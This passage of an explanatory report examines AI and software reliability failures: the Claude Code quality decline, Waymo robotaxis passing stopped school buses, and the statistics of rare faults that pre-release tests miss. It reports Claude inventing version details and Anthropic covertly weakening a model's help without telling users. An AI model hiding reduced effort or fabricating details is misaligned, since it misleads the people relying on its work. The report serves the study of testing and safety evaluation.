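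Anthropic did worse on evaluations. It had promised more sensitive ones, but seven months later it tested the length limit before release with a set too narrow to detect the damage. Engineers used a wider set within days of the release, so one already existed or was easy to assemble.

In 2025, some outsiders doubted that more evaluations were the right remedy. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" in the code that Anthropic published, and by a plan that relied on evaluations instead. Unit tests give clearer results than evaluations, whose scores are noisy. For approximate top-k, a unit test could compare the fast result with an exact sort at many batch sizes. It might still have missed the bug, because the bug came and went depending on the surrounding operations, and a unit test runs a piece of code without them. Unit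 and end-to-end tests also failed to catch the caching bug of 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of each line. Changes that could make Claude less capable would have a waiting period and a gradual release, and the company's review tool would get access to more of the related code. These measures address the faults more directly than those of 2025 did, but none would have stopped a decision like the lower effort setting, since tests had already shown its drawbacks.

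### Doubts about demand and cost

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save some. The company has denied this each time. In 2025 it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in 2026 that "we never intentionally degrade our models".

Demand was a problem. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged capacity problems in July and August 2025, before and alongside the three bugs. In April 2026 the company said that growth had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The measures it admitted to, such as stricter session limits, restrict how much people can use Claude, but they are not evidence that Claude gave worse answers.

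The change to the effort setting is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's denial. The company deliberately chose a default that had scored lower in its own tests, and less reasoning also uses less computing power. However, the model was unchanged, the company announced the new default, and anyone could switch back. The denial is accurate if "models" means the trained networks, but a customer who pays for Claude Code and leaves the settings alone would reasonably understand the word more broadly.

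Evidence from users suggests that some of the decline may have begun before any change described in the postmortem. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same figures. One measure was the number of files Claude read per edit, on the theory that careful work requires more reading.

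| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

Most of the fall came before 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort. The analysis also estimates that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. If these figures reflect a real decline, the postmortem explains only the last part of it.

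The data are not strong enough to establish that. They come from one set of engineering projects, and Claude wrote the analysis. The ratio fell most, from 21.8 to 6.3, during the period that the analysis treats as good, so it can evidently change a great deal without any loss of quality. The user also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in early March, which could have changed both the kind of work and how closely a person supervised it. The length of later reasoning is an estimate, because Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, not the reasoning.

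Cherny mentioned adaptive thinking as another possible cause. Opus 4.6 had switched to this mode by default on 9 February, and in it the model decides how much to reason at each turn. The effort setting was high in all five conversations he read on Hacker News, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented a version number and other details. He wrote that the team was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off for the time being. One user replied that this made a huge difference, while another still got poor results. The date of the switch fits the start of the decline in Laurenzo's data, but Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss adaptive thinking.

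The same analysis gives little support to the idea that Claude gets worse when demand is high. Before Claude Code hid the reasoning, the estimated length of the reasoning was about 10% greater in the evening and at night than in working hours. Afterwards it was about 18% less. According to the document, some of the lowest hours coincide with heavy internet use, but one of its highest values is based on 13 samples.

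Several widely shared measurements were weaker still. On 12 April the operators of the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat, the outside researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of the coding tasks it gave Opus 4.7. But the figure for the older Opus 4.1 was 51%, so this is hardly a decline. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, which would be far larger than anything in the postmortem. The team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan doesn't explain how it got a single figure from these.

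InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. The phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", is not in the sentence that Anthropic published, so it may be a separate instruction. Other users complained that Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model without making this obvious. One pointed out that in an automated process, poor work on these tasks can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

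Much of the anger was about how long Anthropic took to acknowledge the problem. Some users told reporters that the company had "gaslit" them, because its staff at first attributed the complaints to settings and changes it had already announced. LeadDev quoted the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, who welcomed the postmortem but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

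Two months later, Anthropic did weaken a model's answers on purpose. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had designed its new model to give less effective help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic and had disclosed it in a 319-page safety document. After protests from researchers, including some who usually support the company, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The policy was unrelated to demand, so it is not evidence that Anthropic misrepresented the faults in Claude Code. But it makes the company's broad promise in April, never to degrade a model intentionally, harder to take literally.

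## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, updated the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because some had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later, the US road safety regulator was investigating why most of the incidents it knew of had happened after that update.

The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating the incidents, but Education Week (2026) notes that it has no enforcement powers.

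### What the car has to recognise and decide

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side. Texas drivers must come to a complete stop and wait until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The rule also applies to oncoming traffic, unless the road is divided.

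| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Recognise the school bus | The car takes it for an ordinary bus |
| Read its signals | The car misses flashing lights in low sun |
| Work out whether the rule applies | The car treats an undivided road as divided |
| Stop | The car only slows down |
| Wait | The car sets off while the stop arm is still out |

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then moved off too early. The cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

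The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Waymo gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the new method could expose the fault. Suppose a car moves aside when the software estimates at least a 30% chance that a bus is waiting to pull out. If the old method estimates 10% for a bus with its stop arm out, the car stays where it is. If the new method estimates 40%, the car moves aside, even though the rule hasn't changed. The compiler bug in Claude also appeared when engineers changed different code.

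The case that alerted NHTSA happened in Atlanta on 22 September. According to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car with no safety operator approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove down the road past the stop arm on the bus's left side. Waymo gives the same date for the first event it traced to the fault, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so it isn't clear whether this was the same event.

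### The update and the recall

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next scheduled version, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software was supposed to keep the cars stopped for a school bus even if they were in another vehicle's way.

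By then the school district in Austin, Texas, was sending Waymo tickets for illegal passes recorded by cameras on its buses. In its 20 November letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

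The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

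In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owned every affected vehicle and had finished updating them 23 days before it filed, so it had no owners to notify and no updates left to install. The filing still put the defect, its cause and the remedy on the public record, and gave NHTSA a specific claim to check against later events. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) cites TechCrunch as reporting that the regulator can open a recall query if a remedy turns out to be inadequate, which can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall.

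NHTSA can also compel a company to answer questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, contained 12 detailed requests and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond.

A company can also limit where or when its cars drive until it has a permanent repair. Waymo did this in April 2026, after one of its cars encountered a flooded road, by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps as an interim remedy (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Keeping cars off the road at school times would have been a similar measure.

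### Violations after the update

The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes video of the one on 19 December. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes an earlier violation on 1 December, the NTSB lists another on 14 January, and Talk 1370 (2026) reports one on 25 March. All seven happened after Waymo had finished installing the software update.

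| Date | Details |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | The bus's signals had been on for nearly a minute when the car passed |
| 11 December | The violation came one day after Waymo filed the recall |
| 13 December | This was a Saturday, so the date may be wrong |
| 19 December | The car appeared to slow without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it |
| 12 January 2026 | The car stopped, then passed the bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer |
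| 14 January | The bus was on a special-needs route |
| 25 March | Children were boarding the bus |

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented case, which happened on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was travelling towards a stopped bus on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

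The car waited, as the update intended, until a remote worker gave it false information, and nothing checked the worker's answer. This fault was different from the one that led to Waymo's recall. NHTSA had asked Waymo on 3 December how remote workers decide whether a car may proceed. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not explained why the worker answered "No".

### Whether the update worked

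Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the update successfully before release, but did not explain how. A common method is to replay recordings of past failures in a simulator and check that the new software behaves correctly. A car that now waits in every recorded case may still fail in a slightly different one. Suppose its behaviour depends on seven models of bus, four directions of approach, three kinds of lighting and whether other traffic is moving. That makes 168 combinations (7 × 4 × 3 × 2), and recordings of 12 violations cover at most 12 of them. Engineers can also test variations of the recordings, but they may not think to include a remote worker who gives the car a wrong answer.

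A few hours of testing with real buses is similarly limited, because it can reveal a common fault but can't establish that a rare one is gone. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, where the company tested two cars for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo also collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests its engineers were examining how the cars read the signals, an earlier step than the one described in the recall.

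Fixing one conflict between rules leaves others in place. In July 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive cars into freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed. NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update also does not show that they became more frequent, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and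 almost a year had passed since. For example, if there had been 15 incidents in the first nine weeks and 25 in the next 50, most would have come after the update even though the rate fell from 1.7 a week to 0.5.

Austin's records fit such a fall. They show 19 violations in the roughly three months up to 20 November, or about 1.5 a week, and six between 18 November and 14 January, or about 0.7 a week. But schools were closed for part of the second period, and the number of Waymo cars in the city may have changed. A better measure would be how often a Waymo car that encounters a stopped school bus passes it illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of these encounters, but Waymo does not seem to have published the answer, and the total number of incidents is confidential.

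Some of the early violations may also have had a different cause. The district's count began in the first week of classes in August, but the first event that Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than Austin's 19 violations. Violations with another cause could continue even if the recalled fault were completely fixed.

The available counts are hard to reconcile. In November 2026, news reports gave six violations for Atlanta and still gave 19 for Austin, the same number as in the district's letter a year earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin. These figures need not agree, because a violation recorded by a camera, a ticket and an incident known to the regulator are different things.

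The safety researcher Philip Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully address the problem. The evidence supports him if the problem is robotaxis passing stopped school buses. It does not show whether the update removed the specific fault described in the recall, because investigators have published a detailed account of only one later case, which had a different cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

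Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, its later changes may have worked where the November update did not. But the period includes the summer holidays, and an illegal pass leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police confirm it. Waymo has also called for more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to continually updated software, as Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports.

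### Average safety and one repeated fault

In January 2026 a Waymo spokesperson defended the company's overall record, telling FOX 7 Austin that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians compared to human benchmarks", which would be a reduction of about 92%. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers.

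A comparison like the spokesperson's uses the number of injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. The human figure usually comes from police reports and estimates of traffic. People don't report every crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. They also have to match the roads and conditions, because a mile in a city centre exposes a driver to more pedestrians than a mile of motorway. Waymo's statement gives no mileage, method or margin of error, and the company has an interest in the result. But it has a lot of driving to draw on, more than 100 million miles by July 2025 according to NHTSA.

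Even if the figure is right, the school bus fault has almost no effect on it. An illegal pass without a collision is not counted as a crash. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 12 pedestrians and Waymo's cars injure one. If a Waymo car then hit a child while passing a stopped bus, Waymo's total would rise to two. That is still only a sixth of the human figure, even though the company already knew about the behaviour that caused the second injury.

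Waymo made another comparison with human drivers after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an incident unrelated to the bus fault. In a statement quoted by Education Week, the company said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison does not address how the car should drive near a school at drop-off time, which NHTSA is examining.

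A direct comparison of illegal passes would be more useful. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing school buses that school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that the vast majority involved human drivers. Waymo's cars received 24 of the tickets, or about one in 290. But the tickets can't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than people without a figure for the cars' share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If that share was one in 1,000, they were ticketed more than three times as often as it would predict, and if it was one in 100, about a third as often.

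Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo with the people ticketed in the first semester. About 98% of them did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting more tickets. The comparison is partly unfair, because Waymo's fleet drives far more than any one person. But all its cars run the same software, so a fault can recur anywhere in the fleet, and a correction should reach every car.

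The average matters most for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, but deciding whether to repair a known fault requires comparing Waymo's cars with and without that fault. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, accepted part of this in an ABC News interview reported by Good Morning America, saying that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars must also follow the rules of the road.

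The district's demand that Waymo suspend service at school times is harder to judge. During a suspension, some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses and may cause more crashes. That is a serious argument for keeping the cars running, but it depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass stopped buses, which Waymo has not shown.

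## Why tests before release miss these faults

Developers had tested most of the systems described so far. Anthropic, for example, tested the length limit in Claude Code for weeks and saw no loss of quality. Tests miss these faults partly because developers can try only a small fraction of the requests users later make.

Suppose a fault makes one request in 100,000 fail, regardless of what happened on other requests. If p is the failure rate, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

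1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault causes a failure in one of every 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of revealing it, so a developer who runs that many will probably see nothing wrong. If the released service handles ten million requests a day, the fault will cause about 100 failures a day.

| Tests before release | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
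| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% |

The formula assumes that the tester picks requests at random. In the calendar program that breaks on 29 February, a tester who tries 40 random dates has a 2.7% chance of finding the fault, since that date comes up once in 1,461 days. Someone who remembers leap years would find it on the first attempt. Knowing where programs tend to go wrong can save thousands of random tests, but it only helps with faults that somebody can imagine.

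### The rule of three

The same formula shows how much a developer can conclude when every test passes. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

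p ≈ 3/n

If a program passes n tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 such tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at ten million requests a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among them raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or one in 63,000. If the developer then corrects the fault, the count has to start again, because the earlier tests were run on a different version of the program.

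The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use and the tester recognises every failure. A coding agent that passes 300,000 arithmetic tests may still misread a request to delete files.

### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on how often individual faults in the company's software caused problems for customers. Many of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in thousands of years of running time. Customers encountered them anyway because so many machines ran the same code.

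Suppose a fault appears on average once in 5,000 years of running. A company that runs ten test machines for a year has a 0.2% chance of seeing it, while 10,000 customers will together see it about twice a year. If the program has 1,000 faults like this, those customers will have about 2,000 failures a year in total, or one per customer every five years. Testing could find hardly any of these faults, even though together they make the program noticeably unreliable.

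Adams concluded that most of the benefit of correcting faults in advance comes from a few frequent ones, which show up early. A correction can also introduce new mistakes, so he thought the typical user would do better to leave most faults found later uncorrected until they caused a problem. That is sensible when a failure loses somebody an hour's work, but harder to defend when it could injure a child getting off a school bus.

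Few data sets can support this kind of analysis. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM charged customers by machine use and so knew how long its software had run. Most fault records don't include any measure of use, so a hundred reports could come from a hundred users or a million. The counts of Waymo's school bus violations also lack this measure.

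The conditions that expose faults, called triggers, also change after release. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large operating system product for two years after release and found that the mix of triggers shifted. A test that perfectly imitated the first month of use would therefore be less representative of the second year.

### Failure rates too low to test

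Systems that people's lives depend on can require failure rates far lower than one in 100,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about ten billion hours. They calculated how long a test would take, on average, to produce a single failure.

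| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because one failure is weak evidence of the underlying rate. To have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and a 1% chance of accepting one ten times worse, testers have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could usually afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

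They also examined ways to avoid such long tests, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one correction and on 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

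Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Confirming that the failures of a very reliable set of versions are independent would take centuries.

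*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. It argues that testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice each support only limited claims about dependability. Combining them helps, but for some real systems the dependability that can be shown is still several orders of magnitude below the requirement. A society that wants such a system anyway can accept limited confidence in it, or relax the requirement at first and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

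Most AI products don't need aircraft-level reliability. A transcription service that has to keep serious errors below one in 100,000 could, in principle, run the 300,000 tests needed to show that it does. Robotaxis are a harder case. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that an automated car cause at most one death in ten billion miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could demonstrate this only by driving 30 billion miles without causing a death. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 100 million miles by July 2025.

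### Replies to the argument

Butler and Finelli, who made this argument, acknowledge that testing can work for a slow system with quick tests. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion target falls to 16 days. They add that such systems are rare among those that control machinery in real time.

Faster computers also let engineers simulate far more operation than before, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate after 20 years. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more. The simulation may be unrealistic, or the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is correct, may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They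 reject a common reading of their original paper, that nobody can ever demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all cases. He expects safety standards to leave out such measurement because they have to apply to every case, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

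Some engineers refuse to use probabilities for design faults because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Others cite the impossibility of testing as a reason to certify systems without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both groups still have to argue that their preferred practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. The international standard IEC 61508 does recommend probabilistic testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

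Another approach is to change the design. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed pairing a full-featured system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that this reduces the assessor's calculation to plain arithmetic. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and assessors put the chance that the backup contains any fault at one in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in ten million, and assessors can establish this without running ten million tests. This works for an emergency shutdown, which a short program can handle, but nobody knows how to write a short, provably correct program that transcribes speech.

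In his 2025 slides, Strigini concentrates on the chance that a safety claim is simply wrong. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% are much worse, with one accident per 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it faces a risk of about

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the certification was mistaken, so making the good models even safer would hardly change it. A record of safe flights would, because a model that crashes once in 100 flights is very unlikely to complete 1,000 without an accident. A weaker "backup claim" also helps at the start. If engineers could show that even the bad models crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

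### Forecasting failures from near misses

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, so a developer can find out how close it came to a bad answer even when the answer it gave was fine. Ordinary pass-or-fail tests don't record this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used such near misses to predict failures among far more queries than they had tested. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

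They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the behaviour is producing an exact sentence, they can calculate this from the model's word probabilities. For a broader behaviour, they ask the same question a hundred times or more and count how often the behaviour occurs. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include some with even higher ones.

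Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. The scores of the most dangerous queries rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

Suppose, for illustration, that the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries.

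| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. A behaviour that looked almost impossible in the test becomes likely enough to appear about once, on average, when somebody repeats the worst query 60 times.

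To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

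But some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more.

Those results concern the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term for the substance. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. The method also worked fairly well for non-hostile use, where they predicted how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power. This test used multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently in real tasks.

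The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting for a service with a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers expect the pattern to continue that far, but they could not check, because that would mean running millions or billions of queries. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten queries score highest, and it assumes that users will keep asking the same kinds of question. Above all, the developer has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method could estimate how often a scribe will write "fifty" for "fifteen" only if somebody has thought to check for that error.

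### Noise in test scores

Developers who don't know which fault to look for usually compare the new version's overall score with the old version's. If two equally good versions each attempt a different set of 300 tasks and solve about 80% of them, their scores will typically differ by around three percentage points by chance. A real fall from 80% to 77% would be hard to distinguish from this chance variation.

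The number of tasks needed depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance, meaning a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change four times in five. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

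| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 |
| 80% to 79% | about 25,600 |
| 80% to 79.6% | about 158,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks, because the formula for the number of tasks divides by the square of the fall. The coding-agent tests HiL-Bench (300 tasks) and SWE-Clar (100 tasks) can therefore detect only large changes.

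A fault that ruins one task in 200 would cause a fall of 0.4 points. In a service that handles ten million tasks a day, that means 40,000 tasks that would have succeeded now fail. If the developer knows what the fault looks like, it is easy to find, because 600 tasks give a 95% chance of at least one example, by the rule of three. This is why Anthropic's check for unexpected characters is much more efficient than a general evaluation.

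Developers can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose the old version solves and the new one fails 4% of all tasks, while the reverse happens on 1%. The success rate still falls by three points, but about 430 tasks are now enough to detect the fall. This method helps less with language models than with ordinary software, because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next even when nothing has changed.

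Running more evaluations produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent evaluations at 5% significance on a version that is no worse than the last, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change. Investigating every alarm takes time, and a team that has investigated several false alarms may dismiss a real fault. A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but makes real faults easier to miss.

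### Use that differs from the tests

Adding more tests doesn't reveal a fault if none of them include the conditions that trigger it. Developers tested speech recognisers on recordings that all contained speech, so more of these recordings could not have revealed what Whisper does with silence.

A milder mismatch between test recordings and users' recordings can also distort the results. Suppose a recogniser invents text in one of every 100 recordings with a long pause and in one of every 10,000 without one. If 1% of the test recordings contain a long pause, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.02%. If 20% of users' recordings contain one, the failure rate in use will be about 0.21%, about ten times as high, even though the test was accurate for the recordings it contained.

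Companies can narrow this gap by building tests from records of past use or from a trial with real users, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But privacy rules may limit what companies can read, and past use doesn't fully predict future use. People try new things as a product improves, and those who want to misuse it adapt when an approach stops working.

### Answers that nobody can mark with certainty

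Every calculation above assumes that somebody can tell a failure from a success. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it, even for a flight control program with an exact specification. A summary of a medical consultation has no single correct version, so a person or another model has to judge it.

The judge's mistakes limit what the test can measure. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in 100,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers. In 100,000 tests, the judge will flag about 1,000 good answers and perhaps the harmful one. Someone would have to review all the flagged answers to find the harmful one. A more lenient judge would raise fewer false alarms but might also miss the harmful answer.

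The standard used to judge errors can affect a test's result more than the system being tested does. When Fox and colleagues tested AI scribes, the error count depended heavily on how strict the reviewing model was. Including more consultations would have made the count more precise, but it would not have shown which standard was right.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

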